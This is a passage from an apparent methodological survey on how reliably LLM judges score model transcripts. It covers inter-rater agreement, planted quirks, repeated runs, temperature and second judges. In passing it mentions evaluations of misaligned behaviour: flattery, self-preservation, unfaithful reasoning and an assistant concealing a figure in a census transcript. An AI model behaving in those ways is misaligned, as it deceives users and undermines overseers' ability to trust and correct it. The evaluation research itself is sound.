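GPT-4.1-mini detects the values that a text uses as reasons for its advice, and GPT-4.1 then labels each one as endorsed (+1), neutral (0) or discouraged (−1). A fourth label marks a value as absent. The labels have no degrees, so the judge does not have to decide whether a text endorses or discourages a value "somewhat" or "strongly".

The main text of the paper reports a kappa of about 0.62 between the judge and people on 240 texts. For two annotators working separately, it reports 0.75 on whether a value is present and 0.81 on the full set of four labels. The appendix instead gives 0.81 for the annotators' agreement on presence, and attributes the judge's 0.62 to a different set of 160 texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote those 160 texts, and the two annotators settled on a joint label for each. GPT-4o wrote the 240 texts, which the annotators labelled separately.

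The figures of 0.62 and 0.81 therefore describe different texts by different models, and kappa depends on the mix of cases, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much worse the judge is than a person. The gap may understate the difference, because only the judge was compared with a joint label, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's label.

The appendix's figure for presence is probably the right one. Two annotators who disagree about whether a value is present also disagree about the full label. In GPT-4o's replies, the judge found a given value present about a fifth of the time. If the annotators did so at the same rate, a kappa of 0.81 on the full labels implies a kappa of at least 0.79 on presence. It also follows that more than nine in ten of the annotators' disagreements were about whether the text invoked the value, and that when both found a value, they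 almost always agreed on its direction.

The judge is instructed to leave out a value when uncertain, to list a value only when at least 80% sure, and to choose 0 when unsure between 0 and +1. These rules are sensible for avoiding false positives, but they mean the judge will miss endorsements more often than it reports ones that aren't there.

VALDI treats absence as 0 when it compares stated values with advice, so endorsing a value counts as a mismatch if the judge doesn't detect that value in the advice. GPT-4o's stated preference was to encourage benevolence in 82% of scenarios, but the judge detected benevolence in only about 25% of the replies GPT-4o wrote after reasoning step by step. So in at least 57% of scenarios, GPT-4o endorsed benevolence and the judge didn't detect it in the reply.

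The model may have failed to act on the value in those cases, or the judge may have missed it. But their definitions also differed. The model stated its values under textbook definitions, while the judge counts benevolence only when the recommendation clearly puts the welfare of a particular person close to the user first. General kindness does not qualify, so considerate advice about whether to change jobs could be benevolent under the textbook definition and still be judged to lack benevolence.

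If annotators use the judge's definition of a value, their labels cannot show whether that definition matches what the model meant when it stated the value. Rakshit and colleagues refined their definitions by calibrating the judge and the annotators against each other, so the kappa of 0.62 measures only how well the judge applies those definitions.

### How far judge error lowers the alignment score

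Rakshit and colleagues report alignment rates between 0.40 and 0.50 for four models, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. The rate is a macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the labels +1, 0 and −1. Each F1 score measures how well the judge's labels and the stated labels pick out the same cases.

A simple model of error gives an idea of how much the judge lowers this rate. Suppose the judge returns the human label with probability k, and otherwise draws a label at random in the usual proportions. Its kappa is then k, and its macro-F1 against the human labels is:

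macro-F1 = k + (1 − k) / 3

With k = 0.62 this comes to 0.75, so a model that acted on every stated value would score 0.75 instead of 1. If the link between stated values and actual advice has the same form, with strength q, the observed rate is qk + (1 − qk) / 3. Solving for q and removing the judge's error corrects a reported 0.40 to about 0.44 and a reported 0.50 to about 0.60.

So random error explains a modest part of the shortfall, leaving a large gap between statement and advice. The estimate assumes that the kappa would be the same after merging absence with neutrality, and that the three labels are equally common in statements and advice. It also assumes that errors do not favour one direction, but this is unlikely given the judge's instructions.

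One-sided errors can do much more damage, especially to the scores for single values. In 1,000 scenarios with GPT-4o's stated proportions for benevolence, the model would encourage it in 823, be neutral in 174 and discourage it in 3. If the model always acted as it said it would, and the judge missed half of the endorsements but made no other mistake, the score would be 0.71. If the judge also missed the three cases of discouragement, the score would fall to 0.37, because those three cases determine a third of it. GPT-4o's actual score for benevolence in its immediate replies was 0.25, which is lower than both but still weak evidence that the model neglects benevolence. This problem affects the overall rate less because that rate pools all ten values, and discouragement makes up about 9% of GPT-4o's stated labels.

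The paper's main finding is that reasoning before answering lowers alignment, from 0.451 to 0.422 for GPT-4o on the full set. Random error tends to shrink such a difference, so the true drop could be larger. But if replies written after reasoning express values less explicitly, a judge that leaves out doubtful values would produce a drop even if alignment had not changed. Human labels for each kind of reply would distinguish these explanations.

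Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap by rewriting replies with feedback from the judge. Because the same judge then scored the rewritten replies, they also had people compare them with the originals. For 60 scenarios, people saw both replies without knowing which was which and chose the one that better matched the stated values. Leaving out ties, they preferred the rewritten replies in 57% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the method. This supports the conclusion from the judge's scores that rewriting helps, but not all the smaller differences in those scores. Allowing a second rewrite of the final reply raised the judge's score from 0.54 to 0.58, while the share of comparisons in which people preferred the rewritten reply fell from 68% to 65%. With at most 60 comparisons per method, that fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence that people saw an improvement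 from the second rewrite.

### Direction is easier than degree

VALDI's labels record only direction. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale, which is closer to the verdict scale here. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as detaining people without charge after threats to infrastructure, and translated them into seven more languages. Models had to explain in a paragraph whether the action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 then graded each paragraph as strongly reject, conditionally reject, neutral, conditionally endorse or strongly endorse.

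The prompt defines the middle grades by what the paragraph contains. "Conditionally endorse" means the paragraph approves but attaches caveats or requirements. "Neutral" means it avoids judgment or presents competing arguments without choosing a side. This removes one ambiguity in "somewhat", because the grade depends on whether the paragraph attaches conditions, not on how sure the judge is.

Two graduate students in machine learning graded 100 of the paragraphs by the same procedure.

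| Pair | Same grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first annotator | 80% | 97% |
| Judge and second annotator | 62% | 98% |
| The two annotators | 56% | 95% |

The annotators' kappa was 0.43. Grades on opposite sides of neutral are at least two steps apart, so agreement within one grade rules out a reversal. At most 3% of the judge's verdicts reversed the first annotator's, and at most 2% reversed the second's. (The appendix also mentions five disagreements of more than one grade with the second annotator, which is inconsistent with 98% of 100 verdicts being within one grade.) Nearly all the other disagreements were about whether an approval or rejection was conditional, or whether the paragraph took a side.

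In another study, judges almost never disagreed on direction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated why many models contradict themselves by answering yes to both or no to both when asked separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models and independently varied the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. This came mostly from a tendency to choose the word "no" and partly from a tendency to choose the last option. A yes or no from such a model is weak evidence of its view of the dilemma.

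To avoid this, Huang had the models answer in free text. A judge then classified each answer as favouring the greater overall benefit, following the moral rule, or making no clear commitment. Huang gave 23,035 answers to two judges from different model families. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, with a kappa of 0.985. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a decision and the other recorded no clear commitment.

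Huang also swapped the order of the judge's options, replaced their names with neutral labels, and repeated the judgments. None of these checks reversed a committed verdict. Judgments about whether an answer was committed at all were much less stable. The rounded totals imply that the two judges disagreed on at least 39% of the answers that either of them called uncommitted. Such answers are rare in this dataset, so the disagreement hardly affects the overall figure. It could largely determine that figure in a set of agent logs, where most transcripts might be unclear.

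The 99.3% figure measures agreement between judges, which can share mistakes. The human evidence is a single audit in which Huang reread difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels. Huang found that the direction of committed answers was similarly stable, but the boundary between hedging and commitment was again uncertain. Better support for the directions comes from the models' own numerical ratings of each course of action, which involved no judge and correlated with the recorded decisions at a median of 0.87. These ratings support the judges' reading of which side an answer took, but they don't show when a hedged answer should count as a commitment.

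The task was also unusually easy because Huang described two courses of action and asked the model to state its choice. In the census transcript, the assistant never announces that it will hide the second population figure. The judge has to infer this from the log, so we should not expect a result near 99% there.

Agreement is higher on direction than on degree partly because merging grades can raise exact agreement but never lower it. VALDI provides an example outside judging, in which Rakshit and colleagues asked for a model's stated values using some prompts with three options and some with five. Agreement across prompts was 85% on five grades and 92% after merging them into three. They conclude that wording mainly affects intensity. But the three-option prompts had no "strongly" grade, so they could not match a five-option prompt that produced one until the grades were merged.

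People and judges can also disagree about direction when neutral counts as a separate answer. The jury in *Framing the Narrative*, for example, was within one point of people more often than it was on the same side of neutral. Together, these studies support the narrower claim that people and judges agree on which side a text takes when it clearly takes one. They disagree much more about how strongly it does so and whether it takes a side at all. For the preference about uncertainty, one reader should rarely choose "strongly confirms" when another chooses "strongly contradicts". But a text whose only hedge is "probably" could easily get "neutral" from one reader and "somewhat confirms" from another.

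### What averaging over answers gains and hides

Many studies need a score for each assistant and can tolerate errors on single transcripts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured agreement between judges and human raters both on each model's score and on single answers. The study compared how 25 models describe themselves in a questionnaire with how they answer ordinary requests. Each model answered 20 prompts five times, for 2,500 answers in total. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers, but no judge rated models from its own company. In addition, 151 paid online participants gave 906 ratings on a subset of 300 answers.

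People and judges rated five traits on a five-point scale. Guardedness means caution or refusal when a request is ambiguous, and verbosity means unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers. Responsiveness means adapting to the user, boldness means being original and opinionated, and deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. The table gives intraclass correlations (ICC) for single answers, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers rather than the raters. The last column gives ordinary correlations between the judges' and people's average scores for each model.

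| Trait | People with one another, single answers | Judges with people, single answers | Judges with people, averaged by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The ordinary correlation between judges' and people's ratings of single answers ranges from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Guardedness is often visible in the answer, as a refusal or a warning, whereas rating deference requires a reader to decide what the assistant might have said if it had been less deferential. The judges also agreed with each other less about deference, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.83 for guardedness. A preference for telling users about uncertainty is probably between the two in difficulty, because readers can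 easily see an expressed doubt but notice a missing one only if they know there was something to doubt.

Averaging helps because a rating of one answer depends on the prompt, the wording of that answer and the rater's habits, as well as on the model. Over many ratings, these other influences partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula describes the gain. If a share r of the variance in single ratings comes from stable differences between models, the average of n ratings has a reliability of:

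reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Contreras estimated the reliability of people's average scores by randomly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. Reliability was 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference, with a median of 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman-Brown formula, these figures imply that stable differences between models account for about 4% of the variance in a single rating of guardedness and about 1% for deference. A single rating therefore gives almost no information about a model, and even the average of 37 is a noisy reference, so some of the remaining disagreement between judges and people comes from noise in the human ratings.

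The higher correlations do not make individual verdicts more accurate. A researcher who wants to read the transcripts that contradict a stated preference still has to rely on individual verdicts, to which the lower figures apply. A constant shift in the judges' ratings also leaves the correlation unchanged. If the judges rated every model one point more guarded than people did, the correlation would still be 0.78, but the number of models above some cut-off would change.

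Averaging scores preserves any error that the judges repeat across a model's answers. The judges' average verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the answers, while people's correlated at 0.44. The judges seem to have rated length, while people paid more attention to whether the extra material was requested. If a model writes long answers because its users ask for detail, the judges would give every answer too high a verbosity score, and averaging over more answers would make the wrong result look more certain.

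The sample probably made agreement look better than it would be on typical answers. Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover low, middle and high judge scores. Spreading the scores out this way is good for finding rare cases, but it also tends to raise correlations. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 answers instead of the 300 that people had read, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for guardedness and from 0.38 to 0.25 for deference. With only 25 models, the 95% interval for the 0.63 correlation is 0.18 to 0.84.

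### From "as consistent as people" to "correct"

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In EUDAIMONIA, where the verdict is simply whether there is a violation, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In the study by Samway and colleagues, the judge matched each annotator more often than the annotators matched each other.

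A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose two annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their errors independently. They agree on 68% of cases. A judge that copies the first annotator's verdicts but gets another 5 cases in 100 wrong agrees with the first annotator on 95% of cases and with the second on 65%, an average of 80%. By the usual standard it is more consistent than the annotators, but it is right on only 75% of cases.

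The human rights study shows a milder version of this imbalance. The two annotators gave different grades to 44 of the 100 paragraphs. On those 44, the judge agreed with the first annotator 18 more times than with the second. The first annotator may have graded more accurately, or the judge may simply have similar tendencies to the first annotator. Finding out which would require the two annotators to discuss the 44 paragraphs or a third person to grade them.

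Small samples add more doubt. On 200 texts divided evenly between violations and non-violations, a kappa of 0.71 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, twice the gap in EUDAIMONIA. Many checks are smaller. The one for the evaluation tool Bloom used 40 labelled transcripts. If a judge reverses 3 verdicts in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Samway and colleagues' main experiment produced more than 63,000 paragraphs, so that range would mean about 600 to 5,000 reversals.

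The 100 paragraphs also came from only six of the eleven models in the main results, with between 11 and 24 paragraphs from each. Claude Sonnet 4, which endorsed restrictions least, was not among the six. The two annotators gave the same grade to only 2 of GPT-4o's 11 paragraphs (18%). That could be chance, or GPT-4o may write the kind of balanced paragraph that is hardest to grade. If its paragraphs are harder to grade, an average over all models overstates how well anyone can grade them.

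A human-labelled sample can be large overall but contain too few examples of a rare label to measure the judge's accuracy on it. If 5 of 100 transcripts contradict the stated preference and the judge finds 3 of them, its estimated sensitivity to contradictions is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The other 95 transcripts don't narrow that interval. Researchers can narrow it by having people label more of the transcripts that are likely to contain contradictions, but they then need to allow for the uneven sampling when correcting the judge's results.

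The choice of annotators also affects the standard. VALDI's two annotators had trained on the definitions and reached a kappa of 0.81. The online participants in the study by Contreras had two practice items, and their agreement on single answers was between 0.18 and 0.43. The tasks differ, so training is not the only possible explanation. But researchers can raise human agreement by teaching everyone the same convention, and a judge that matches the trained annotators has learned that convention. The match does not show that ordinary users would read the transcript in the same way.

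Annotators also need to know that they are reporting what a text does, not what they think of it. Samway and colleagues asked four computer science students for their own ratings of 20 of the scenarios, on the same five-point scale. The students gave the same rating in 21% of pairwise comparisons, far below the 56% agreement on grading what a model had written. One student never chose "strongly endorse" and another chose it for 40% of the scenarios. Annotators for the uncertainty preference should mark whether the assistant disclosed its doubt. If they mark whether disclosure would have been useful to the user, their disagreements about good advice will look like errors by the judge.

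Some human checks cover the materials instead of the verdicts. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study of behavioural dispositions, for instance, three annotators checked the two prepared actions in each scenario. This prevents an error that agreement on verdicts would miss, because a judge and a person can both correctly match an answer to an action that doesn't represent the preference. It does not measure how often the judge matches an answer to the wrong action, so a thorough validation also needs a human check of the verdicts.

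A judge's severity matters most when a study compares judged text with answers that need no judge. Samway and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios directly, from 1 to 5. Since the judge graded only the paragraphs, a lenient judge would make the models look more willing to restrict rights in prose than in numbers. If all the judge's disagreements with the second annotator were in the same direction, they would shift the average by about 0.4 of a grade. On the 20 scenarios, the grades for nine models' paragraphs differed significantly from the four students' ratings, by 0.28 to 0.85 of a grade. A shift of 0.4 could account for the three smallest of these differences.

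A judge's scores can agree well with people's and still lead to a different conclusion. For responsiveness, the judges' and people's average scores in Contreras's study correlated at 0.59 when the judges rated all the answers. But the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores and at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher using only the judges' scores would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' scores, so the usual corrections for style would not have revealed the problem. The evidence that self-descriptions match judges' scores better than people's is limited, with a p-value of 0.04 from a single test that was not corrected for the four other traits. Contreras suggests that the judges' scores and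 the self-descriptions may reflect the same idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

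## Checks with planted behaviour, repeated runs and second judges

Human labels are slow to collect, and labellers often disagree, so researchers also test judges in ways that need few or no labels. They plant a known tendency and see whether the judge finds it, give the judge the same transcript again, or have another judge assess it. These checks are good at exposing a bad judge, but a judge that makes the same mistakes every time can still pass them all.

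### Planting a tendency in a model

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher specifies, such as flattery. A model invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge reads each transcript and scores the behaviour's presence from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or above counts as an occurrence.

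Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters its users, so there is no true rate to compare with Bloom's. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote ten system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), each telling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to adopt one quirk. The quirks included growing more excitable as the conversation went on and defending the moral worth of objects. They generated 50 transcripts from each prompted model and 50 from the same model without the prompt, repeated this three times, and hid the prompt from the judge. The prompted model scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks.

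The tenth quirk was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so the judge had no difference to find. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of transcripts, then:

difference in measured rates = difference in true rates × Youden's J

When the true difference is zero, a perfect judge and a useless one both measure zero, so the self-promotion result is no evidence against the judge. The formula also implies that, for the other nine results, the measured difference is a lower bound on J, because the true difference cannot exceed 1. If a judge counts a quirk in 70% of the prompted transcripts and 10% of the unprompted ones, its J is at least 0.6. It could be much higher, because the prompted model may not have shown the quirk every time.

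Prompted models do seem to disregard their instructions at times. For a quirk that Gupta and colleagues call contextual optimism, 60% of the prompted model's transcripts scored 3 or lower and only 24% scored 7 or higher. Either the model often ignored its instruction or the judge often missed the quirk. Researchers can't tell which from this comparison, because they know what the model was asked to do but not what it did in a given transcript.

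A weak result can also come from the conversations. The excitable model scored about 6 points above its baseline when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but 1 point above it when GPT-5 did. The same judge scored both sets of conversations.

Gupta and colleagues checked scores on single transcripts by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing the results with the scores from 11 judges. The rank correlation with the hand scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.75 to 0.93 and 0.57 to 0.86, so it is uncertain which of the two agrees better with the hand scores. The comparison also favours both models, because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying these models' mistakes.

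Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best on low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10), which suits a tool that counts only high scores. But a 6 and a 7 fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so a study with mostly moderate transcripts would contain more errors than this sample suggests. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no pattern beyond heavy jargon and borderline behaviour.

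These judges are all from 2025, and newer models have replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to which judge to use now. The November 2026 comparison described below uses newer judges, but it has no human labels.

### Planting behaviour in a transcript

A researcher who edits a transcript knows what it contains. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software, released that February through the research institute RAND, that makes such edits automatically. The software takes a judge, its rubric and some sample texts, and produces altered copies of the texts, each with a known correct verdict. One test rewrites an answer so that it breaks the rubric. Others change only the layout, wording or length, and another submits identical copies to the judge. For agent logs, one model plans a series of edits, another makes them message by message, and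 a person can correct the result.

The researchers planted violations in 16 agent logs and edited another 16 to comply with the rubric.

| Judge | Planted violations found | Compliant logs wrongly flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0.63 |

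Gemini and Opus have the same J but opposite weaknesses. The hospital in the earlier example, which is most concerned about false confirmations, should prefer Gemini, because Opus misses more of the logs in which the agent broke the rule. But with 16 logs per cell, the difference between 14 and 11 could be chance. A person also had to correct 14 of the 16 logs with violations, mainly because the safety training of the editing model, GPT-4o, interfered with the edits.

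Dev and colleagues also conclude that changes in layout harm judges' performance more than changes in wording. Their evidence for this is weak, because they compare each verdict with the expected grade rather than with the judge's own verdict on the original. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the four judges gave the expected grade to an average of 37.5% of identical copies, so they missed it on most essays even when the layout was unchanged. They gave the expected grade to between 35% and 52.5% of copies with a new layout. On one of the two safety benchmarks, layout changes made little difference and paraphrases did more harm. On the other, HarmBench, the judges did worse after layout changes, but each test had so few texts that the drop is hard to interpret.

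Another option is to build the texts from parts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote ten checkable claims for each of 15 science questions and assembled 210 short answers, each containing a random subset of the claims. Missing claims were usually replaced with a sentence on the same topic that said something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. It was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts, and nearly all the errors were missing claims that it accepted. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present.

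The same method would work for the uncertainty statement. A researcher could replace "I am not sure about this particular drug" in the grapefruit transcript with "Drugs can affect people differently", which sounds cautious but doesn't say that the assistant is unsure. A judge that errs like Haiku would sometimes count the substitute as a disclosure and so overstate how often the assistant discloses uncertainty. Known labels also show which checklist lines produce the most errors. Five of Zhu's 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few definitions might remove many of them.

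### Planted quirks are easier to find than real preferences

Zhu had to make the test harder because, on an earlier version, judges from the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the correct totals, which left no errors to study. Bloom's quirks have a similar weakness, because Gupta and colleagues gave the judge the same description of the behaviour that they had used to instruct the model. Using the same description avoids the mismatched definitions that complicated VALDI's benevolence scores, but a preference acquired in ordinary training has no such description.

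Prompted quirks also show up in answers on unrelated topics. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three quirks, including a preference for Italian dishes when food comes up. When they trained the quirk into a model, it appeared in at most 1% of answers on unrelated topics. When they put it in a prompt, it appeared in up to 12.5%, even after they revised the prompts. A judge reading a prompted model's transcripts therefore sees the quirk more often and in odder places than it would see a natural preference, such as one for reporting uncertainty, which may amount to one clause in a long answer.

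Szablewski and colleagues used several training methods to plant the same quirks in models, producing versions that showed each quirk about equally often. They then searched for the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity, and their success varied widely with the training method. The result may not carry over to judges, which read text, but it is a reason to test a judge on quirks planted in several ways, since one set may happen to be easy to detect.

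A judge that misses a quirk its target was told to display will probably miss subtler behaviour too. Failing a planted test is therefore strong evidence against a judge, much stronger than passing is in its favour.

### Asking the same judge again

Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied far more, particularly for self-preservation, for reasoning that misstates how the model reached its answer, and on transcripts with higher average scores. Under Bloom's cut-off, a transcript that averages 7 may therefore count as an occurrence in one run and not in the next.

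In a separate test, the researchers generated five new conversations from the same scenario. Results varied most for scenarios with mid-range average scores. This variation includes changes in the assistant's behaviour, so only repeated scoring of the same transcript isolates variation in the judge's scoring.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated each judgment 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from that judge's majority verdict. The rate was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15.

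Averaged over all questions, the majority verdict from 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority from all 50. On the 15 unstable questions, 15 runs were needed for 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. The number of runs needed depends on how consistent the judge is. If a judge returns its usual verdict in 96% of runs, one run is nearly enough, but if it does so in 60% of runs and otherwise returns the opposite, a majority of 11 recovers the usual verdict only about 75% of the time. Running every transcript a few times and spending the remaining runs on those where the verdicts split is therefore more efficient.

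The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for transcripts that plainly confirm or contradict a statement. A researcher who recovers the majority answer of 50 runs has found only that judge's usual answer, and two judges' usual answers differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to preference judging, in which the judge grades one text at a time. Twelve judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts, scoring each answer ten times. The most stable judges gave their own most frequent score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least stable in 40–50%.

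The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Some judges averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for answers that another model had marked as the worse of a pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50% of pairs and the same score in 43%. If a preference judge behaved like this, it would give "strongly confirms" both to a full account of the assistant's doubts and to a lone "probably", and almost everything would pass a cut-off of 7. Bloom's judge does not seem to have this problem. It gave many low scores, perhaps because it scores a specific behaviour rather than general quality.

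Girrbach and colleagues' remedy is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to the scores:

score = sum of (each score × its probability)

A judge that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 then gives 4.4 every time, which removes the run-to-run variation and breaks most ties. The method raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. It still treats the grades as equally spaced, though the theory of graded verdicts gives reasons not to. It also did not work for the judge Prometheus, which could not follow the required prompt.

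### Why temperature zero does not make a judge accurate

Researchers often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Suppose that for the grapefruit answer with only "probably", a judge gives "somewhat confirms" a probability of 55% and "neutral" 45%. At a temperature of 1, it returns "neutral" in about 45 of 100 runs. At zero, it returns "somewhat confirms" in all 100. If people call the transcript neutral, setting the temperature to zero has raised the judge's error rate on it from 55% to 100%. The repeated runs also no longer show that the two verdicts were almost equally probable.

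In Yagubyan's test, setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of departures from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences on the provider's servers. The order of the answers may be another cause. The main experiment shuffled the two answers between runs, and if the runs at temperature zero did the same, a preference for the first answer would also produce changes at any temperature.

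The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which psychologists use for tests made of yes-or-no items, measures how consistently the items rank the texts. Like kappa, it depends on the mix of texts as well as on the judge, so it can be low even for an excellent judge. Zhu calculated a coefficient of 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts, which looks poor, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the texts differed from one another.

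### Looking for signals where there are none

A judge should also not report a difference where there is none. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical texts and counted how often they declared one better. "Dark current" is the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark. The same judges also chose between a good answer and a worse one, under neutral instructions and under stricter ones. The table shows results for two of the judges on 102 tasks.

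| Judge and instructions | Declared a winner between identical texts | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

Under strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B always calls a tie when the texts are identical, but it misses two-fifths of the real differences, mostly by calling ties there too. A judge that always declared a tie would also be perfect on identical texts, so Usami and colleagues test for real differences as well. Even with 0 errors in 102 comparisons of identical texts, the true error rate could be as high as 2.9%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

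Identical texts are also the easiest ties to recognise. In a smaller experiment, three judges correctly declared ties on all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty texts. The researchers then showed them 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, with each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B declared a winner every time, Qwen2.5-14B 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 26% of the time.

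One objection to such results is that the two answers were not really equal, so Usami and colleagues used computer programs instead of ordinary-language equivalents in their main study. For 96 pairs of differently written programs, they proved that both gave the same output by checking every input in a limited range. Three other judges, including the newer Qwen3.8, declared a tie on every pair. This is a better result, but the programs were simple and the judges had been told to ignore style.

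A preference judge that reads one transcript at a time needs a different version of the test, using transcripts that offer no occasion to act on the stated preference. The sorting transcript is one example, and any verdict on it except "no evidence" is a false signal. A researcher can generate hundreds of such transcripts without having anyone label them. Even a low rate of false signals matters when occasions are rare. If 80 of 100 transcripts offer no occasion and the judge finds a confirmation in 3% of those, it adds two or three false confirmations to perhaps 15 real ones.

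### Asking a second judge

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) studies what AI assistants leave out after storing a preference such as "prefers short, simple answers". In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. One assistant replied "Under an eave or awning" and did not mention the danger of carbon monoxide. Two judges released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, graded each critical fact as present, vague or absent. They also recorded whether the answer gave any sign that it had left something out.

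The judges agreed on 78% of the three-way grades, with a kappa of 0.60. They agreed slightly more often on the sign of an omission, 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25 because more agreement was expected by chance. If A is the observed agreement, the agreement expected by chance is C = (A − kappa) / (1 − kappa), which is 0.45 for the three-way grades and about 0.75 for the sign of an omission.

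Chance agreement is that high because one verdict is much more common than the other. If both judges saw a sign equally often, and in fewer than half of the answers, each saw one in about 15%. In 100 answers, both would then see a sign in about 5, only one would in 19, and neither would in 76. Nearly all the answers on which they agreed were ones in which neither saw a sign. Of the answers in which at least one judge saw a sign, both did in only about a fifth.

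Cahyono deals with this by calling an omission silent only if neither judge saw a sign. Whether a rule that requires agreement is cautious depends on the claim being tested. This one is cautious for the paper's claim that assistants omit facts silently, because every disagreement between the judges counts as disclosure. It would be generous if the claim were that assistants disclose their omissions, because it would count about 24 of the 100 answers as disclosing, compared with 5 if both judges had to see a sign.

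Much of the disagreement about whether a fact was present seems to come from one judge being stricter. The judges disagreed on 18% of these verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Luna marked fewer facts as present for every assistant, by 12 to 20 percentage points. For the net difference to be that large, it must have been the stricter judge in at least five of every six disagreements. In the threshold model, its boundary for "present" is higher. Human labels could show which judge's boundary is closer to people's, but Cahyono did not collect any.

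### Voting, debate and shared errors

If two judges disagree, a researcher may want to add more judges and take a vote. Repeated votes from the same judge add little, as the theory of combined verdicts predicts, because repetition can't give a judge an ability it lacks. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, which is no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

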